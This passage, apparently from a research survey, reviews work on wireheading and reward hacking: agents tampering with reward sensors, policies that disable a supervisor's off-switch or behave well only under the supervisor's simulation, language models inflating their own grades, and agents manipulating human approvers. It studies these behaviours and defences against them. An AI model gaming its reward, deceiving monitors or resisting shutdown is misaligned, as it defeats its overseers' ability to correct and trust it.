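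where the sum runs over states, rewards and utility functions. The agent thus predicts which state it will reach and which reward it will see, updates its beliefs about the true utility function, and scores the state with those updated beliefs.

This alone does not prevent wireheading. After observing r in state s, the agent believes only in utility functions that give s the value r, so the formula reduces to the expected observed reward. Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions for which

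B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r, in every state s that the action might produce. The rewards it expects to see must be as likely as the rewards it thinks the state deserves.

In one worked example, a chess program can reach a neutral position worth 0 or lose the game. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the correct utility function, on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another, on which losing is worth +1. Without the constraint, its best plan is to lose and jam its sensor at +1. After seeing that reward, the program would conclude that losing is worth +1, so the plan has a value of 1. The constraint excludes this plan because the program would be certain to see +1 in a state that it gives only a 1/3 probability of being worth +1. The constraint allows losing with an intact sensor, but the value of that plan is (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral position.

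The constraint keeps the agent from steering its beliefs, as in an unriggable process, but the agent can still learn from the rewards it sees. Because it scores states with the beliefs it will have after the evidence arrives, it lacks the realistic agent's reason to stop learning.

One test of the idea used a toy problem with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: intact, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The constrained agent derived its beliefs about utility from two states where the experimenters knew the sensor was intact. Under most settings, the constraint then allowed it to choose only states with an intact sensor.

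The constraint doesn't detect every faulty sensor. In the neutral chess position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the constraint. Everitt and Hutter argue that this matters little, because breaking the sensor would take extra effort and gain the agent nothing. More seriously, B and C must agree wherever the sensor is intact, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works when B and C agree only roughly. They also analyse just one action followed by one reward, whereas a delivery robot acts thousands of times and could tamper gradually.

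### How standard algorithms respond to being overridden

These agents are mathematical ideals, and an engineer who runs a common learning algorithm has not explicitly chosen any of them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines the related question of whether a policy learns to avoid interventions when a supervisor, a fault or a safety rule sometimes replaces its chosen action.

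Whether an agent would protect or rewrite its evaluator depends on how its algorithm computes its targets. Q-learning uses the value of the best-scoring next action, even if a supervisor would block it. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of a single next action. Langlois and Everitt distinguish Virtual Sarsa, which draws that action from the policy, from Empirical Sarsa, which uses the action actually carried out. They prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, provided they keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa avoids states where interventions are likely, but ignores the risk when choosing its current action. Methods that directly maximise total reward, such as evolution strategies, which favour whole policies that collect more reward, take full account of interventions.

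The test was a task that an agent can do in simulation or in reality. Completing it honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw earns one more point in either place. When the agent goes to reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. In 10% of cases, the environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs gave the same result. The average returns below follow from the rules of the task.

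| Algorithm | Place chosen | Policy in simulation | Policy in reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and behaved honestly both there and in the supervisor's simulation would average 1.8. The evolution strategy scored higher by producing a policy that behaves well in the simulation but exploits the flaw in reality. As in Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training, selecting whole policies by their total reward favoured a strategy that step-by-step learning missed. Q-learning earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider it preferable here because its repeated attempts to exploit the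 flaw show the supervisor that the reward function is faulty.

Two further tests show the drawback of ignoring interventions. In one, an agent can disable a switch that a supervisor uses to stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the supervisor's intervention as an override, but they would have to know in advance which changes count as damage and which as oversight.

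Langlois and Everitt used tiny environments, and their interventions changed the agent's actions rather than its evaluator. Everitt and colleagues still took the results to suggest that agents trained with Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to their reward function, while agents trained with some versions of Sarsa may anticipate them. It would be risky to assume that a large system trained with Q-learning would also ignore such changes, since it might learn to plan.

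### Avoiding experiences that would change its desires

An agent that plans can protect its values without access to its own code by avoiding experiences that would change them. Byrnes argues that agents will by default try to limit changes to their desires, and gives the example of a non-smoker who doesn't crave nicotine but knows that smoking could create a craving. The non-smoker uses their present desires to judge what life as an addict would be like, and decides not to start.

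This kind of avoidance could keep an agent from wireheading. If Byrnes's agent with the reward button foresees that shorting the wire would change what it wants, it can avoid the wire because it currently wants button presses. The robot that skips the docking station uses the same reasoning to keep a bad reward function.

Byrnes doesn't consider such resistance inevitable, since an agent could also come to help the process that edits its desires. Whether it resists or helps depends on its present desires, which can include desires about its own desires. For example, someone may go to the opera hoping to come to enjoy it. Similarly, an agent that wanted its values to match its designers' wishes could seek correction, and current-function evaluation would then favour the docking station. But this only helps if the agent already has that desire and understands the designers' wishes accurately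 enough to recognise a real correction. An agent may also fail to protect its desires because it doesn't foresee the change, just as many people acquire addictions that few would knowingly choose.

### Screening experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns current-function evaluation into a working safeguard for standard algorithms. The agent may have any experience, but it learns from an unexpected one only if its current evaluator scores the resulting policy favorably. The method, MCVL, works with algorithms that learn from stored transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

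The agent first needs experience that contains no reward hacking. From this it trains a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a critic. When a new transition arrives, it goes through the following check:

1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent stores the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the agent copies its networks and trains two policies for the same number of updates. One learns from the stored data plus the new transition, the other from the stored data alone.
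3. The agent freezes its present reward model and critic and uses them to score both policies over several simulated runs from the same starting states.
4. If the policy trained with the new transition scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the transition. If not, the agent discards it and restarts the episode.

For a simulated run of n steps, the score is

Σ γ^t R̂(s_t, a_t) + γ^n Q(s_n, a_n)

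where the sum runs from t = 0 to n − 1, R̂ is the reward model and Q is the critic. The new transition can't raise its own score by changing the evaluator, because the evaluator stays frozen during the comparison. Between checks, the reward model and critic keep learning from the transitions that the agent has stored.

For example, if the delivery robot found a button that gave 50 points, the first forecast policy would head for the button and the second would keep delivering parcels. A reward model trained before the discovery would assign no reward for the button, so the first policy would score lower and the robot would discard the experience.

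Opryshko and colleagues found that they needed to compare two forecasts. In early trials, they compared one forecast policy with the present policy, and the forecast sometimes won only because it had trained for longer. Checking the policy before and after a single update also did not reliably prevent hacking, because the policy changes only after the critic has begun to assign the new behaviour a higher value. By then, both the critic and the reward model score it favourably.

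Opryshko and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the scores of both forecast policies are within ε of their true returns, then accepting a transition can lower the forecast policy's true return by at most 2ε, and the check never rejects a transition that would raise it by more than 2ε. With exact simulations and enough runs, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the critic. With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, as in most of the small grids, this is about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. A reward model that is wrong by 0.05 per step could thus contribute almost 0.8 to ε. In practice, both policies face the same evaluator, so many of its errors should cancel. On the other hand, the largest errors may occur in just those situations that the initial data never covered. The guarantee also applies to one transition at a time, so small losses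 from many accepted transitions could add up.

### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid tasks, using the Q-learning variant Double DQN, and on three simulated robots, using TD3. In each task, the observed reward includes a flaw:

| Task | Intended goal | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A square at the bottom pays 5 points |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden square | The penalty applies only when a supervisor is present |
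| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds, not rocks | A switch makes each rock pay 10 points |
| Reacher | Move an arm to a target | Holding the arm in a certain place for 15 steps pays 50 points |
| Ant | Walk forwards | Hard impacts at speed inflate the reward |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Running with the front close to the ground inflates the reward |

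For the grid tasks, the initial data came from safe versions without the flaw. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely trigger the flaw. The comparison included the same algorithms without MCVL, an "oracle" that trained on the true reward, and a policy that stopped learning after the initial training. Each ran ten times per task.

The unprotected algorithms exploited the flaws. By the end of training, MCVL performed about as well as the oracle on the intended goal in all seven tasks. On the robots, it did far better than the policy that stopped learning, so it did more than preserve its initial behaviour. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the 5 points didn't interfere with moving the box, MCVL accepted every transition and learned the best policy.

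A simpler safeguard did nearly as well, however. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and let the policy and critic learn from its predictions, with no check on new transitions. This matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks, so most of the protection there may come from using a reward model that never learned about the flaw. The clearest evidence that the check helps comes from Absent Supervisor, where the simpler method's performance collapsed and nine of its ten runs did worse than the worst oracle run. The simpler method also did badly on Tomato Watering, but there MCVL had the extra advantage of a simulator that could tell real tomatoes from the bucket's illusion. A policy can still exploit an evaluator that is protected from change. In one Ant run, the simpler method's policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and the predicted return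 rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

Opryshko and colleagues also considered a common alternative, penalising a policy for straying from a trusted one. For each grid task, they checked whether any penalty strength would rank the oracle's policy above both the trusted policy and the hacking one. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength did so in any run, under any of the four versions they tried. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable strength existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the version. They ranked finished policies and did not train new ones with the penalty, so the results show that its strength is difficult to choose, but not how such training would turn out.

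Without initial training, MCVL did no better than the unprotected algorithm. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training were enough for all ten runs to avoid the flaw. Giving rejected transitions a large negative reward worked less well than discarding them. These penalties accumulated in the stored data and kept the harmful policy from emerging in the forecasts, so MCVL's check could no longer recognise it. In Absent Supervisor, detection became less reliable when the number of supervisors increased from one to ten. The change was purely visual, but it made the reward model's predictions inaccurate.

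The method also takes a lot of computation. With the standard settings for the grids, each check takes 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps. The robots needed checks only when a reward was surprising, so their total training time rose by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2. Most experiments scored the forecasts with the environment's true dynamics, which an agent outside a simulation wouldn't have. A learned model worked equally well in Box Moving, the only task in which Opryshko and colleagues tried one.

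MCVL can't help if the initial evaluator already rewards the wrong behavior. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. If the reward model had learned to score the bonuses highly, circling would have passed the check. They also warn that a poor initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences. If the label-waving robot used MCVL and engineers began sending accurate rewards, the robot could discard the transitions that would correct it, because a policy that learned to hand over parcels would score worse under the old reward model.

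## Experiments with language models that score their own work

A language model can serve as both policy and evaluator. It writes an answer and then grades it, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. This is attractive because human ratings are expensive and people may not know the right answers to the hardest questions. But the policy and its evaluator may share weights, so an update intended to improve the answers can also change how the model grades them.

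The grader can be a frozen copy of the model, saved before training. It can also be the model being trained, in which case every update to the policy also changes the grader. Or it can be a separate model, either frozen or trained alongside the policy.

### When inflating the grade beats doing the task

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, work out when an agent does better by controlling its reward channel than by doing its task. In their setting, the reward depends on what the agent observes, not directly on the state of the world. Task actions affect the observation only by changing the world, whereas a manipulating action changes the observation itself. With rewards between 0 and 1, they assume that:

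- the manipulating action always brings an expected reward of 1;
- no task action brings an expected reward above some limit r_task, which is less than 1;
- the manipulating action is available in every state.

Like the hedonistic chess program, an agent that manipulates at every step collects the maximum, 1/(1 − γ). An agent that takes a task action now and does as well as possible afterwards collects at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The advantage of manipulating is therefore at least

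1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task

If honest work earns at most 0.8, manipulating is better by at least 0.2. This difference doesn't depend on the discount factor, so even an agent that considers only its next reward would manipulate.

The proof's assumptions exclude any agent that is penalized for manipulating or sometimes can't do it. A model that receives its own grade as reward satisfies them by construction, provided that honest grades would average less than 1. Its action is a pair (y, g), where y is the answer and g is a grade between 0 and 1, and it can write g = 1 after any answer, including nonsense. However, the result describes the best policy, which training might not find.

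### Grades that set the reward and grades that do not

To see what training does find, Africa and Ting trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
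|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same grading prompt, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting the grade set the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Training used REINFORCE, which made an answer and its grade more likely whenever the reward exceeded its recent average.

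When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was about 0.55 on summaries and near zero or negative on the other two tasks. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can inflate its grades without abandoning the task.

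For summaries, "accuracy" is a ROUGE score, which measures how much of its wording a summary shares with a reference. A good summary can score low on this measure, so a model that grades such a summary at 0.7 isn't necessarily overconfident. This mismatch affects both conditions, so the difference between them, 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37, is a better estimate of what the reward added.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because an ambiguous task makes honest work look less rewarding, so the certain reward from a top grade becomes attractive earlier. A simpler possible explanation is that the same behaviour produces higher inflation wherever accuracy is lower, since a model that always writes 1 has an inflation of exactly 1 minus its accuracy.

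The experiment can't show that either model intended to raise its reward, or even represented the link between grade and reward. Suppose a model writes 0.6 half the time and 1.0 half the time, for an average reward of 0.8. Training makes the 1.0 grade more likely because its reward is above average, and the 0.6 grade correspondingly less likely. The same updates would shift a table containing only the probabilities of the two grades towards 1.0. Once nearly every grade is 1, no reward exceeds the average by much, so training also has little signal left for improving the answers.

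The Honest condition doesn't train honesty either. The external reward for an answer doesn't depend on the grade the model then gives it, so the direct update to the grade is zero on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. The condition shows how a model grades itself when training neither rewards high grades nor corrects wrong ones. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even then, for example to influence whether engineers deploy them. They did not test this, and the two models they used are small.

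### Learning from its own preferences

A model can train on its own grades without getting any reward for high ones. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted a grader that could improve during training, since a frozen reward model stays only as good as the human preferences behind it. They used Llama 2 70B in both roles. It first learned from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, chosen because the grades ranked the answers as people had. Each round of self-training then had four steps:

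1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model grades every answer out of 5, three times, and the average becomes the score.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. Training makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one, and the resulting model starts the next round.

This training applies only to the answers, and it uses only the order of the grades. If the model gave every answer 5 out of 5, there would be no pairs to learn from. The grade inflation that Africa and Ting produced would therefore not benefit this model, although answers that appeal to the grader's biases can still win.

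Two rounds of self-training raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.94% to 20.44%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model's own grades also agreed more closely with human rankings. It did not improve at mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. As an outside check, Claude 2 compared successive versions of the model to determine when to stop training.

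*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role for the same model. As meta-judge, it compares pairs of its own judgements of an answer, and training makes the preferred judgement more likely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went through four rounds, with training for the judge only in the first two. The table gives its win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, beside those from self-rewarding alone:

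| | Self-rewarding | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

Without a correction, answers in this kind of training grow longer every round because the judge gives long ones higher scores. In both versions in the table, the winner was therefore the shortest of the top-scoring answers. The meta-judge had the same length bias, so a filter removed pairs whose preferred judgement was too long. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also reports that the judge drifted towards high scores and that the meta-judge became more biased. Training the judgements themselves can therefore shift the scores even while the answers improve.

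These win rates come from GPT models acting as judges. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such judges can be biased and tend to favour models similar to themselves, so a rising win rate is weaker evidence than a rising number of correct answers.

### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Mathematics allows a firmer test, because researchers can check the final answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a model's confidence as its only reward. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. The confidence score is

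(1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ p_i)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, p_i is the model's distribution for token i, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The score is high when the model strongly favours a few continuations. For each problem the model wrote seven answers, and training favoured those with above-average confidence.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared this reward with two others. Accuracy on two mathematics tests and two programming tests was as follows:

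| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement with its most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Its own confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding a model's confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers on mathematics, and better on code. Some of the gain in such experiments comes from skills the model already had but did not show. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, largely because before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

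Zhao and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they maximised confidence directly by differentiating the score. As in the earlier formula for steering a critic, this also rewards changes to the scoring function. Their main method does not reward those changes, because it treats each score as a fixed number and uses it only to decide which answers to favour.

An even simpler reward is agreement among a model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times, and gave each answer 1 point if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on three competition tests it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched that of training on correct answers.

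The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as in training with correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed as the model's self-assigned reward jumped. After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This policy maximizes the reward because 32 identical answers always agree.

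*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that, while training on science questions, learned to discard the results of its reasoning and answer 0, even when the reasoning was correct. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned full reward because every attempt ended in 0.

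### Why accuracy rises and then falls

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared a reward based on agreement with four based on confidence. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly all the settings they tried, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favoured very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Accuracy fell more slowly with the agreement reward and with the confidence score that Zhao and colleagues used.

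He and colleagues explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. Let p be the probability of the most common answer to one question, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. If a round of training reached its optimum, the new probability would be

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. A real update moves the probability in the same direction, but less far. He and colleagues prove that the model ends up always giving the answer that was most likely at the start, if that answer's probability keeps rising and no other answer overtakes it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, and *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) argues that the winning answer is settled early in training.

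This theorem explains the rise in accuracy better than the collapse. If the model's most common answer to each question never changed, accuracy on the training questions would end at that of the first majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single attempt. Accuracy can collapse only if the most common answer changes from correct to wrong on some questions. The theorem treats each question separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them, so a behaviour that is rewarded on some questions, such as always answering 0, can spread to the rest.

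Experiments with small training sets fit this account. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training always collapsed with sets of 512 or more problems, but not with sets of 32 or 128. With 32 problems, the model soon agreed with itself on all of them and stayed close to its original policy. Shafayat et al. saw the same stability with a test of 30 problems, and suggest that training runs out of signal once the answers agree. With a large set, the model keeps seeing new problems, and giving the same answer to all of them becomes easier to learn than the mathematics.

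Training on a small set does not guarantee progress, however. When *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on that 30-problem test, agreement rose much faster than it did in training with correct labels, but accuracy did not rise with it.

### Frozen and co-trained graders

A frozen grader can resist exploitation better or worse than a changing one, depending on what stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues compared confidence scores from the model in training with scores from a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the policy exploited the frozen copy by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score, and its accuracy collapsed. Training with the changing grader remained stable.

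Shafayat and colleagues collected the original model's majority answers once, before training, and used them as labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with majority votes from the changing model, and accuracy was comparable.

The two results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues froze a scorer that scores whatever the policy writes, so the policy could search for text that the scorer overrates. Shafayat and colleagues froze a list of answers, which the policy could not change, and it earned a point only by giving the listed answer, right or wrong. A frozen list can't reward answering 0 to everything unless 0 is already on it, but its labels never improve.

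The changing scorer kept working longer than the frozen one in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but He and colleagues found that the same kind of confidence reward fails in longer training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to a reward that the current policy produces from a single version of the data, and reports more stable training after separating the reward from that single view.

*Cooper* (2025) tested reward models separate from the policy. A policy trained against a frozen reward model collapsed around step 120. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52%, while its reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model kept learning alongside the policy, rewards stayed near 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%. That is barely above the peak accuracy with the frozen model, so co-training mainly prevented a loss. An update can close a loophole only if it contains some evidence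 that the exploited answers are bad, so a grader that keeps changing won't necessarily prevent collapse.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another loophole in a frozen reward model, which had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this by apologising persistently, until training collapsed. The paper proposes continually updating the reward model using the policy's hidden states, the internal activations it produces while processing a text. These differ between answers that exploit the reward model and answers that don't, so they give the reward model information it could not get from the text alone.

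Some frozen judges are harder to exploit than others. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges that reason before giving a verdict and judges that don't. Every policy reached almost the maximum reward. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard. By its scores, the policies trained against non-reasoning judges had severely exploited them, while those trained against reasoning judges kept improving. Most of that improvement came suddenly, after 700 to 1,000 steps, when the policies had probably found an effective strategy. Since the gold standard is also a language model, the strategy might be better writing or something that misleads both the gold standard and the training judge.

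*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) keeps a weaker judge frozen and changes its input. Two copies of the policy argue with each other, and training rewards each according to the judge's verdict. The paper measures exploitation by how much the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth falls during training, and it fell less with debate. The judge doesn't need to improve if each copy has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

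### What separates improvement from inflation

For self-scored training to work, the model's preferences must favour correct answers before training starts. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low uncertainty. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was right. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Models also differ in how long their preferences remain a useful guide. With agreement as the reward, a base version of Llama collapsed by step 40, while a fine-tuned Qwen model's rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout.

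He and colleagues also picked 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong, and training on them still raised accuracy on other tests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation in whole batches of problems, examining whether the errors in the votes have a shared component. On this view, unrelated errors can partly cancel when training combines the updates, but a shared error, such as a preference for answering 0, would accumulate. The proportion of wrong labels may therefore matter less than whether they all change the policy in the same way.

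Problem difficulty matters for a similar reason. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, accuracy continued to improve over three passes through the data. They could select these problems without correct answers, by choosing those on which the original model's answers agreed most often. A labelled test set of about 170 problems, 1% of DAPO, was also enough to stop training close to peak accuracy. The model's own reward kept rising, so it could not have shown when to stop.

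Other safeguards act during training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over. It adds that such safeguards still tie the reward to the model's own answers, so they can't independently guarantee correctness. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a policy learned to praise its own output to sway a judge. Part of the remedy was to base a fraction of the reward on fixed rules, which praise can't influence.

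A model can grade itself more reliably when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression is hard, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic. The model wrote solutions, judged them and received its own verdicts as reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered while the true score kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

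He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the model still gives the verdict and may apply the external rules of arithmetic badly. After the recovery, the rewards' accuracy settled only somewhere above 50%, and the base model succeeded with just one of the two checking prompts. An ordinary program that evaluates each expression would remove this weakness, but no such program exists for judging news summaries.

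## An imagined ideal judge as a source of reward

People often judge their own conduct by imagining what a person they respect would think of it, since no program can check whether someone has behaved well. An artificial agent could do something similar with a modelled judge, an internal model of a person or ideal observer whose predicted approval acts as reward. Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) describes how the human version works and how it fails.

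### Smith's impartial spectator

Smith argues that we judge other people's conduct by imagining ourselves in their place and asking whether we can share the feelings behind it. To judge our own conduct, we try to see it as an impartial spectator would, meaning someone who understands our situation but has no stake in it. Smith writes that in doing so he divides himself into two people, one who acts and one who examines and judges. He thinks we learn to do this from living among other people. Someone who grew up alone, he argues, could not judge their own conduct or the beauty of their own face, because they would lack the mirror that other people's reactions provide.

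In Part III of the book, Smith distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. One of his examples is a liar who entertains people with adventures that never happened and enjoys their applause. Someone who wanted to deserve praise would get no pleasure from that applause, but could be content with a good action that nobody will ever hear about. The liar's reward comes from listeners he can fool, while the other person's comes from an inner judge who would know that the story was false.

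The inner judge can know the facts and still be unfair. Smith argues that we take a partial view of our own conduct both when we act and afterwards. Strong feelings distort our view at the time, and after they cool, thinking badly of ourselves is so unpleasant that we often "purposely turn away our view" from whatever might make the verdict unfavourable. He calls self-deceit a "fatal weakness of mankind" and compares someone who examines himself honestly to a surgeon whose hand doesn't tremble when he operates on his own body.

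Smith also uses this weakness against philosophers who held that people perceive right and wrong through a special moral sense. He replies that people with such a sense should judge their own passions more accurately than those of others, because they see their own more closely, but they actually judge their own less accurately. This is less surprising if people rely on an imagined judge that they learned from others and now operate themselves.

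His remedy starts from judgements about other people. We see cruelty or greed more clearly in others because we have no conduct of our own to excuse. From many such cases we form general rules, which can restrain us when we are biased about our own conduct. In machine-learning terms, the judge is trained on examples in which the agent gains nothing from a favourable verdict.

Smith adds that the judge within us often needs the presence of a real spectator to wake it and remind it of its duty. He thinks we learn the most self-control from the spectators who indulge us least, so he advises people in distress to seek out strangers. He also thinks moral feelings are most easily corrupted when an indulgent spectator is close by and an impartial one is far away. Smith drew this from everyday life, not experiments, but he anticipated most of the difficulties that AI researchers have since raised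 about modelled judges.

### Approval now and approval later

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2018) separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem is the agent's incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. Current-function evaluation removes this incentive. The hard problem arises when the agent's utility function depends on how much a person likes what the agent does. The agent then has no reason to rewrite its own code, but it can still score well by deceiving or manipulating the person.

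Approval-directed agents, an idea of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, are a possible answer. They apply the solution to the easy problem a second time, with the person's judgement in place of the utility function. Let A_later be the approval that a person will express after the agent has carried out plan p, and let A_now(p) be the approval that the person would give the plan today if they understood it. One agent chooses the plan with the highest

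E[A_later | p]

and the other chooses the plan with the highest

A_now(p)

The delivery robot's manager might give these ratings out of 10 (the numbers are invented):

| Plan | Her rating afterwards | Her rating of the plan today |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcels on time | 7 | 7 |
| Deliver late and falsify the log | 8 | 1 |
| Drug her so that she adores the robot | 10 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the manager's later approval drugs her. It would deliver the parcels instead if it used her present judgement, because it would then score the drugged future by her undrugged standards.

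Demski's description of approval-directed agents is narrower than this example. The agents he describes maximise approval of each individual action and do not plan for the greatest approval overall. Such an agent gives up much of the benefit of planning ahead, except where the person can foresee where an action leads. Demski therefore leaves open how it could compete with systems that do plan. He also leaves open how anyone could trust the learned model of the person's judgement.

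It is hard to avoid having the agent consult a learned model that predicts what a human judge would say, instead of the judge. Byrnes points out that one person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that useful work by a highly capable AI might require billions or trillions of evaluations. No company could hire enough people to make them. People might also be unable to read the plans, which would be written in the terms of the AI's own world model.

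### How Alex's model of Hugh protects the real Hugh

Byrnes argued in 2026 that human pride already works somewhat like an approval-directed agent. In his example, Alex takes pride in being honest, partly because he greatly admires Hugh, who loves honesty. A few words of approval from Hugh would delight Alex, and Alex may be confident that he could get them by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest.

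If Alex cared only about Hugh's future reaction, he would have a good reason to try the trick. But as Alex considers the plan, he also imagines what Hugh would think of it. The imagined Hugh knows about the trick, because Alex does, and finds it appalling, so the plan feels bad to Alex before he acts. His model of Hugh evaluates his plans and keeps him from manipulating the real Hugh.

Byrnes doesn't claim that this always works. Alex might deceive Hugh anyway if other desires outweighed his discomfort. The mechanism depends only on Alex believing that Hugh values honesty, whether or not the real Hugh is honest.

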